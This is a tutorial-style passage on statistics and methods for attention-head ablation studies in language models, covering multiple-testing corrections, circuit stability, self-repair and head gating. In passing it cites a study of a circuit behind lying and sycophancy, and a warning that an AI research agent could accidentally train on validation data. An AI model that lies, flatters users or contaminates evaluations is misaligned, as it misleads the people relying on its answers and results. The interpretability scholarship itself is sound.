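To study how Pythia language models acquire abilities during training, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, took the last checkpoint that failed a task and the first that succeeded. They gave the earlier checkpoint the later one's attention pattern, one head at a time, and ranked heads by how much the probability of the right token changed. Many of the top heads were attention sinks. One possible reason is that a head that turns into a sink stops adding unhelpful material to the residual stream, which raises the right token's probability even though the head doesn't contribute to the task.

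Baherwani and colleagues discarded every head whose attention to the first token had increased at all positions between the two copies. They chose this filter because excluding heads whose strongest attention always goes to the first token missed heads that were still turning into sinks. They applied it before selecting the top 16 heads, so their list can't show how much the discarded heads contributed.

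A filter of this kind could also remove heads that matter. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* found that ablating a head with a high sink score barely changed the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studied models that handle several kinds of input, found that ablating some sink heads clearly improved performance, while ablating others with similar scores damaged it.

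To control for general damage, Kadir and Sonntag masked sink heads and other sets of heads likely to disrupt the model, then compared questions that needed the image with questions that the text alone could answer. The control sets scored 0.002 to 0.010 on this contrast, against 0.112 for the heads they had found. Yet masking the control sets' attention to text lowered the probability of the right answer to the text questions by 0.23 to 0.78, so the model did need those heads, though not for looking at the image.

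Comparing zero and mean ablation is a quick check. In a language model, the first position can attend only to itself, so if every prompt opens with the same token, its value vectors are the same every time. A head that puts all its attention on that position therefore always has the same output, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation leaves in place. If a head has a large effect under zero ablation and almost none under mean ablation, it may well be an attention sink, and its attention pattern can confirm this.

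## How are hundreds of measured effects tested statistically?

A sweep over a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 average effects, and hardly any will be exactly zero. Some of the variation between heads is due to chance. A statistical test can estimate how much, but any one test accounts for only some of the choices that could have changed the results.

### Where the variation comes from

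Researchers often compute a confidence interval for an effect by *bootstrapping* over prompts. They store the edit's effect on each of the $N$ prompts, draw $N$ of these values at random with replacement, and average them. They repeat this many times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Huang used 2,000 resamples in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. Resampling takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run again.

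The interval shows how far the average might move with other prompts of the same kind, but most other sources of variation need their own repetitions:

| What could have been different | Does a bootstrap over prompts cover it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same templates | Yes | The bootstrap itself |
| The templates | No | Resample whole templates, or report each one |
| Random replacement values | Only if each prompt has its own random donor | Draw new donors |
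| Random control sets | No | Draw more sets |
| The split into discovery and held-out data | No | Repeat the selection with other splits |
| The random seed used in training | No | Repeat the sweep on separately trained copies |
| The training checkpoint | No | Repeat the sweep on other checkpoints |

Templates can matter more than the number of prompts suggests. Suppose an experimenter writes 50 prompts from each of four templates. A head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, and between prompts of one template with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is then

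$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{4}+\frac{0.5^2}{200}}\approx 0.106$$

A bootstrap over the 200 prompts gives a standard error of just under 0.04, because it treats them as 200 independent cases. Adding more prompts from the same four templates would hardly reduce the true uncertainty.

An average over templates can also combine different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging scores over a dataset assumes that the model uses the same computation for every example, and that the usual workflow never tests this assumption.

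For claims about training, the sample size is the number of trained models, no matter how many prompts are run on each. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which ablates directions in activation space, tests whether a direction matters in a given model by comparing it with 500 random directions at the same layer. To test whether removing part of an architecture matters, it instead compares separately trained models, in one case eight of one kind and four of the other.

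### False positives among 1,024 heads

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the *null hypothesis* is true. The null hypothesis might be, for example, that a head matters no more than its controls. If this is true of every head, about 5% of the tests will still give a p-value below 0.05. With 1,024 heads, that is about 51 false positives.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,024 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/1,024, or about 0.000049, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%.

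Many sweeps can't produce a p-value that small. Huang's formula, $(k+1)/(B+1)$ with $k$ of $B$ controls doing at least as well as the head, never goes below $1/(B+1)$. To reach the Bonferroni threshold, the experimenter needs

$$\frac{1}{B+1}\le\frac{0.05}{1024}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B\ge 20{,}479$$

With Huang's 1,000 controls, the lowest possible p-value is about twenty times too large. If each head needs its own set of control edits, using 20,479 controls per head requires about 21 million evaluations.

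Using $k/B$ instead is a mistake because it can be zero, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. A head that is no different from its $B$ controls is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it has a $1/(B+1)$ probability of coming first, which makes $k/B$ zero. In their example, a program tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes will have a "p-value" of exactly zero even if none of them matters, and no correction can remove them, because zero is below every threshold. Among 1,024 heads with 1,000 controls each, we should expect about one such head.

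Adding controls can reduce a test's power, as *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) shows for tests of this kind. At a threshold of 0.05, a head tested against 19 controls has to beat all of them. With 38 controls it still has to beat them all, which is harder, because a single failure gives a p-value of 2/39, or 0.051. With 39 controls, one failure is allowed. It therefore makes sense to choose $B$ so that $B+1$ is a multiple of 20, or of 20,480 for the Bonferroni threshold above.

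Nearly every edit changes the output a little, so with enough prompts, a test against the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect will flag most of the heads. It is more useful to compare the heads' effects with those of controls.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Two common procedures are less strict than Bonferroni. Both sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.

The *Holm procedure* compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it limits the probability of any false positive to 5%, however the tests are correlated.

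The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts that result and all those above it. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. In an invented example with eight heads, Bonferroni accepts two, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
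|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.120 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.750 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Holm correction suits a paper that makes a claim about each head it names, where one wrong head would be a serious error. It never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, though with 1,024 heads the two give nearly the same results. *Refit the Probe* used Holm for its eight main ablation tests, and all corrected p-values were at most 0.02. With 500 random directions, the smallest possible corrected value was 0.016.

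Benjamini–Hochberg suits a shortlist for further experiments, where two false leads among 40 heads are acceptable. It can also need far fewer controls. If 100 of the 1,024 heads beat every control, 204 controls per head are enough to accept all 100. If only one head does, each head again needs 20,479 controls. The standard guarantee holds for independent or positively correlated tests, which is plausible but not certain for heads measured on the same prompts. A stricter version works for any correlation and divides the thresholds by about 7.5 when there are 1,024 tests.

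The correction for multiple testing should cover all the tests in the study. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which includes head ablations in a model of gene activity, pooled 95 p-values from all its confirmatory analyses and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them, after which 63 remained significant.

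### Why the top of a ranking looks too good

A correction for multiple tests does not correct the size of an effect. The heads at the top of a ranking will still tend to look more important than they are, which is why Huang measured them again on held-out data. The invented example below shows the true effects, which an experimenter never sees, beside two measurements:

| Head | True effect | Discovery data | Held-out data |
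|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| F | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

The experimenter selects heads B and C, which average 0.15 on the discovery data, although their true average is 0.075. On the held-out data they average 0.07, which is close to the true value because the noise there did not influence the selection. The held-out data corrects the estimate, but it can't recover head A, which was not selected even though its true effect is as large as B's.

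The bias grows with the number of heads. Suppose that none of 1,024 heads has any effect and that each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The five largest measured effects will average about 0.057 nats, and an ordinary 95% interval around each will usually exclude zero. If the same five heads are measured again on fresh prompts, their expected average is zero.

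The agreement between two halves of the data gives a rough idea of how much selection inflates the top effects. If true effects and errors are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 between the halves means that a top head's true distance from the average is, on average, half the measured distance. Huang's two halves agreed almost perfectly, so selection probably inflated those effects only slightly.

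Erramilli reduced the bias during selection by ranking heads on the lower end of a bootstrap interval instead of the average, and selecting at most two heads from any layer. This rule penalises heads with noisy measurements, but it doesn't remove the bias completely.

Held-out data can be used for only one test, because an experimenter who looks at the result, chooses a different head and tests again is using that data to select heads. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that an AI system doing research might accidentally train on validation data, and that no correction can make the resulting p-values valid. It proposes running the optimisation code in an environment that doesn't contain the validation data.

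### How much do results change when the data change?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measure how much it varies. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and used each one to search for a circuit, with fast gradient-based estimates of how much each connection, or *edge*, matters.

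Méloux and colleagues also measured the effects of single edges exactly in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, a *coefficient of variation* of 0.5. For the gradient-based estimates, the coefficient was often above 1. They see this as evidence that an edge's effect is volatile rather than fixed. But the average effect can be estimated precisely even when effects vary between prompts. With a coefficient of 0.5 and 100 independent prompts, the standard error is only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability in the circuits must therefore come from later steps, where a small change in a score can move an edge across the cut-off.

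To compare two circuits, they used the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average under bootstrap resampling was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, that means they share about 72% of their edges. The average hides large differences:

| Model | Task | Mean Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
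|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | Mary and John | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Mary and John | 0.39 | 66% |

A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of the inputs is a poor explanation even if it is stable, so the last row provides little evidence about good circuits. The Greater-Than row is more worrying because its circuits fit much better and still changed a lot.

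Circuits varied less across newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than across bootstrap samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while individual edges vary with the sample. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the new datasets probably differed from the original data in other ways too. For Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary and John task, disagreement with the model fell from 66% to 15% on the new datasets.

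The choice of method also mattered. Across 330 circuits found for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small with different settings, 464 of 32,491 possible edges appeared at least once, but only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This threshold is much harder to meet for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, and most of the circuits found for the Mary and John task in the instruction-tuned Llama had between three and nine edges. A sweep of exact ablations avoids part of the problem, since it has no approximation error and can report every effect without a cut-off, but any "top five" the paper selects from those effects is subject to the same instability.

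### Hypothesis tests for whole circuits

An earlier attempt to bring formal tests to this field came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They tested six published circuits, two of which engineers had built into the network by hand, against three ideals:

- the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often (equivalence);
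- with the circuit removed, the network's performance should be unrelated to the intact model's (independence);
- removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a random edge added to it (minimality).

The two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for induction passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for the Mary and John task and for Greater-Than passed none of the tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit without making it less faithful to the model.

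The null hypothesis in Shi and colleagues' tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the test finds evidence against it. With few prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Their Bonferroni correction over edges also makes it easier to pass, because an unnecessary edge becomes harder to detect. They acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. An equivalence test of the kind used for MambaVision would instead pass a circuit only if there were enough evidence for it.

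Shi and colleagues' more flexible tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, it has to beat significantly more than 90% of them, which in practice means at least 96. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size made from the remaining edges. But for the Mary and John and Greater-Than tasks, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing everything when the replacement values came from altered prompts. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

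Later studies test stability and interpretation separately. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched for copying circuits in five Pythia models, using common words for some searches and rare words for others. They ran each search three times and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but these differences don't seem to reflect specialisation. Edges found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

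Their null result is unusually informative because they report how sensitive the test was. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, so smaller advantages remain possible. They also ran the method on small transformers they had trained to use two different rules, and it detected the difference.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search. Their program deletes each example with probability $p$, searches for a circuit in what is left, and repeats this many times. It keeps a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches include it, rejects it if more than $\tau$ exclude it, and otherwise makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

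$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

For $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, $r$ is 5, so protecting against five changes requires running the searches on about a tenth of the data. *CIRCUS* (2026) takes a similar vote across analysis settings, and its strictest version keeps only the edges that every setting selects.

### A stable result can still be wrong

None of these procedures can detect an error that is the same every time. One can write a measured effect as

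$$\hat E_c = \text{lost content}_c + \text{edit artefact}_c + \text{sampling error}_c$$

Adding prompts shrinks only the last term. If zeroing a head always pushes the network into an unusual state, the head will rank high on the discovery data, on the held-out data and in every bootstrap sample, and its effect will remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. A hook in the wrong place would also give a reproducible ranking of the wrong quantities. Similarly, if every photograph of a crocodile in a dataset includes water, *Certified Circuits* could certify a component that detects water.

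Huang's ranking of heads in GPT-2 small was stable too, although the evidence that the top heads serve copying in particular was not.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for multiple tests. In the paper's version, many activations of a language model with random weights correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would remove most such findings, but other methods find effects well above chance in random networks. For those cases, the paper recommends running the entire analysis on a randomised copy of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly larger effect. In a sweep, this helps only if the randomised network can do the task to some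 degree.

### What a paper should report

A reader can check most of the problems above if the paper gives enough detail. For a sweep, that means

- the effect of every component, including small and negative ones, in a file or a figure;
- an interval for each effect, with a statement of what was resampled;
- the number of tests, including those on other models, metrics and replacement values, and the correction applied to them;
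- the rule for selecting components, when the experimenter fixed it, and which data it used;
- the number of random controls and the smallest p-value they allow;
- the results for other templates, seeds and checkpoints, or a plain statement that the experimenter tried only one.

Null results belong in the same tables as positive ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of a circuit shared by lying and sycophancy, tested three kinds of intervention on six models and reported all 18 corrected p-values. Fourteen were below 0.05. Two of the other four came from Qwen3-8B, where the behaviour was already at its ceiling of 100%. The remaining two came from Llama models in which the edit covered less than 1% of the heads or the behaviour was already rare. Without these four results, readers could not see where the method stops working.

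## Why can a component matter and yet show no effect when removed alone?

Even a precise estimate of almost zero doesn't show that a component is idle. Xu found four attention heads whose joint removal does far more damage than their separate removals suggest. They belong to a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads, which Xu trained on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task. In this task, a text gives a secret code word, continues with other material, and then asks for the word. Zeroing heads in the first layer had these effects on accuracy:

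| Heads zeroed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 together | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 together (matched control) | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 heads of the layer | 0.129 | 0.714 |

The four single losses sum to 0.366, little more than half the joint loss. Head 3 would probably look unimportant in a sweep. The matched control shows that removing four heads from this layer does not always break retrieval. Removing the other 12 heads as well adds almost no damage.

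Xu concludes that the full effect requires removing all four heads. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't test removing pairs or triples, and removing just heads 14 and 15 might be enough. Accuracy may also exaggerate the gap between single and joint removal, because it misses smaller losses.

### Direct effect and total effect

Single removals can miss a component because of *redundancy*, when several components can do the same work, or *self-repair*, when other components change their outputs after an ablation and partly restore the result. Redundancy doesn't hide a head if, for example, two heads each add 2.0 to the logit difference and nothing else changes, because removing one still lowers the difference by 2.0. But if both supply the same signal to a later head, and either signal is enough for that head to find the right word, removing one may have no effect.

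To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separate what a component writes towards the answer from what happens when it is gone. Because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $C^i$, the metric is a sum too if the final normalisation keeps the scale it had in the unedited run:

$$m=b+\sum_i w\cdot C^i$$

Here $w$ is the direction in the stream that raises the metric, and $b$ is a constant. The *direct effect* of component $i$ is its term, $w\cdot C^i$. The *total effect* is the fall in the metric after ablation, once every later component has responded, and this is what a sweep measures. Self-repair is the direct effect minus the total effect, assuming the replacement's direct effect is about zero.

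Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and later heads add back 1.4 when it is removed:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Unedited | Head ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Later heads | 0.5 | 1.9 | +1.4 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

The sweep records 0.6, less than a third of the direct effect. This correctly measures how much the network would lose without the head, but greatly understates how much the head writes towards the answer. The direct effect can mislead in the opposite way, since an early head that only supplies information to later heads may have a direct effect near zero and a large total effect.

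### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues noticed the problem in 2022 while studying the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Some heads, which they called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called *backup* name movers, began to do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this effect. Removing three name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects.

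McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation when they ablated whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, on factual prompts. They called it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Many heads in the later layers of several model families had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

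One cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

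If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is $0.30-0.51=-0.21$. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and treat it as a rough indication. The observed repair also depends on the replacement value. In one head of Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

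Another cause is *anti-erasure*. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few MLP neurons often produce much of this effect, but the neurons differ between prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that can also produce it, by attending to the word the model is about to predict and lowering its logit. Two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary and John task.

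Networks can have backups for a removed component even though they never met such damage in training. Rushing and Nanda speculate that this happens because many layers correct errors that remain in the answer being built up in the residual stream. If an early head doesn't copy the name, the signal that a name is needed remains in the stream, and a later head responds to it. They note that induction heads, for instance, don't seem to be repaired in this way.

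### Newer tests

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to wake up. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later direction $r$, such as a neuron's output vector. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Instead, they found roughly straight lines:

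$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the unedited network, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when they carry the opposite answer. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means the direction contributes more as the verdict neurons contribute less, and this relationship already exists before any ablation. In the worked example, the later heads' contribution could rise from 0.5 to 1.9 or from −1.4 to zero, and the sweep would record 0.6 in both cases. Only intermediate doses show whether the change is gradual.

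Lines fitted to three doses also predicted other doses fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). But Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and tested these models on only one task. In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same law. They attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they examined to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The metric may explain part of the gap. Rescaling changes a measurement in proportion to its size, and a difference between two logits is usually much smaller than a single logit. In the normalisation example above, a logit difference of 3 would gain only 0.06 from the 2% change in scale.

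Repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that retrieve the correct name in Pythia models of six sizes. They compared the models at an equal loss of direct contribution, 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12. The smaller model's copy-suppression heads subtract more to begin with, so the model regains more when that suppression eases.

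Gupta and colleagues also saw repair when they degraded heads instead of deleting them. They used a deliberately poor method to store the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at very low precision. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. These proportions are similar to those in the worked example.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. The trend with size was observed mainly in one task and one model family, so assuming that self-repair is negligible in current models would be risky.

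### Interactions between components

The *interaction* of two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects:

$$I_{ab}=E_{ab}-E_a-E_b$$

An effect here is the unedited metric minus the edited one, so a positive interaction means that removing both components does more damage than the sum of their single effects. If two heads compensate for each other's removal, with single effects of 0.1 each and a joint effect of 1.5, the interaction is +1.3. A negative interaction is typical of a chain. If head B only passes on what head A supplies, removing either head may lower the metric by 1.0, and removing both may also lower it by 1.0, so the interaction is −1.0.

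The size of an interaction depends on the metric, since effects that are additive in logits may not be additive in accuracy. Measuring it also requires size-matched controls, like those used for the group ablations in MambaVision.

A model with 1,024 heads has $1{,}024\times1{,}023/2=523{,}776$ pairs, over 500 times the number of heads. Ablating random groups of heads can reduce the number of runs. Testing every pair can still miss heads that matter. If any one of three heads can do a job alone, all three single effects and all three pairwise interactions are zero, and the damage appears only when all three are removed. The model has 178 million possible triples, which is too many to test exhaustively.

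*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids listing combinations by running the sweep twice, once on the intact network and once with a chosen set of heads already removed. It ranks the remaining heads by how much the size of their ablation effect grows. If $S$ is the removed set, the change in head $u$'s effect is

$$E_{S\cup\{u\}}-E_S-E_u$$

This equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, between $u$ and members of $S$. When $S$ was the three name movers, the method scored 0.941 at identifying the backup heads, where 0.5 is chance. The best score computed from the intact network alone was 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depth gave 0.40, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

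However, the experimenter has to choose $S$, and if two heads compensate for each other and neither stands out in the first sweep, the experimenter has no reason to put either one in it. The method was also much less precise elsewhere. Across four kinds of head group, its scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Shapley values

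A *Shapley value* gives each component a single number that includes its interactions. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to neurons in 2020. Imagine removing all $n$ components one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of component $c$ is the extra damage at the moment $c$ goes, averaged over all possible orders $\pi$:

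$$\phi_c=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi\Big[E_{B_\pi(c)\cup\{c\}}-E_{B_\pi(c)}\Big]$$

Here $B_\pi(c)$ is the set of components removed before $c$. The two heads have single effects of 0.1 and a joint effect of 1.5. Each head is removed first in half of the orders, which adds 0.1 damage, and second in the other half, which adds 1.4, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. The values always sum to the effect of removing everything, in this case 1.5.

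The average can be hard to interpret. A head with no interactions and an effect of 0.75 when removed alone has the same Shapley value as a head that has almost no effect unless its partner is removed too. Most of the networks in the average are also badly damaged, since on average half of the other components have already been removed when $c$ is. Those cases may be of little use for studying how the intact model works.

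Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the effect of every subset of heads. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers sample orderings of the heads instead. Even for Xu's four heads, the experiment covers only six of the 16 subsets, so their Shapley values remain unknown.

### Causal head gating

Instead of testing combinations, one can let an optimiser search for them. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of every head by a *gate* between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. They freeze the model's weights and train only the gates, all at once, to predict the right text. With $G_{\ell,h}$ for the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they minimise

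$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term measures how badly the gated model predicts the target text $y$ after prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate's value, limited at both ends. A positive $\lambda$ therefore favours open gates and a negative one favours closed gates. Without this term, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous, because the head might be essential or the optimiser might have had no reason to close it. Nam and colleagues first train the gates with $\lambda=0$, then continue twice from that point, once with each sign. The two results, $G^+$ and $G^-$, determine each head's role:

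| Role | $G^+$ (open gates favoured) | $G^-$ (closed gates favoured) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

If either of two heads can do a job alone, ablating them one at a time may show no effect for either. When gate training favours closed gates, it can close one head's gate but not both, so one head is classed as facilitating and the other as irrelevant. Another training run may swap the two, so repeated runs are informative.

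In four Llama 3 models, the heads' roles changed a lot between ten runs with different random seeds. On syntax questions, 68% to 73% of heads, depending on the model, had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in one or more runs, but at most 1.5% did in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% did in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many different sets of heads, each sufficient for a task. Unstable training of the gates could also explain some of the variation.

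To check the roles, they opened and closed gates one after another in order of score. Removing facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and removing interfering heads raised it until none were left. The results are encouraging, but the test is somewhat circular because they ran it on the same gated network that had produced the scores.

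The second check used activation patching to find heads that infer a task from examples or follow abstract patterns such as ABA. These heads had significantly higher facilitation scores than the other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, which is lenient because so many heads score highly at least once. The gates also share the weaknesses of zero ablation, because a closed gate sets a head's output to zero.

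### What to do after a null result

When a head's single effect is close to zero, its direct effect is worth calculating next, because the unedited run already contains everything needed. A large direct effect beside a small total effect points to self-repair. The experimenter can then ablate the head again while holding later components at their outputs from the unedited run, so that they can't respond. Gupta and colleagues did this for groups of name-retrieving heads on 2,000 new prompts (all figures in logits):

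| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with free response | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Ordinary ablation in the smaller model would make these heads look slightly harmful, but holding the other heads fixed reveals a loss of 0.73. In the larger model, the loss with both groups held fixed is greater than the contribution removed, so it can't simply be the heads' "true" effect. Holding some outputs fixed also changes what the remaining components receive, and may create a combination of activations that no prompt produces.

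Freezing therefore needs its own controls. Gupta and colleagues also froze heads that had barely responded, and did a no-op run. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, with the name movers removed, freezing the eight known backup heads of GPT-2 small caused a loss of 0.57 logits. Freezing eight random heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37, so a single random set would have been a poor comparison. The experimenter can also freeze the normalisation scale to see how much normalisation contributes.

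A small direct effect is less informative, because the head may act through later components that have another source for the same information. It then makes sense to ablate the head together with likely partners, such as heads with similar attention patterns, and compare the result with matched control sets. If the sweep found some strong heads, the experimenter can also remove those and measure the weak ones again. Another way to choose partners is to compare the direction that one component writes with the directions that later components read, using only the weights. Ahmad and colleagues did this for the verdict neurons and found that closer matches tended to have stronger measured coupling (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82).

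If these edits show no effect either, the head may still matter on other prompts. The backup name movers contribute relatively little to the Mary and John task while the main name movers are intact, but Rushing and Nanda saw them copy names in ordinary text without any ablation.

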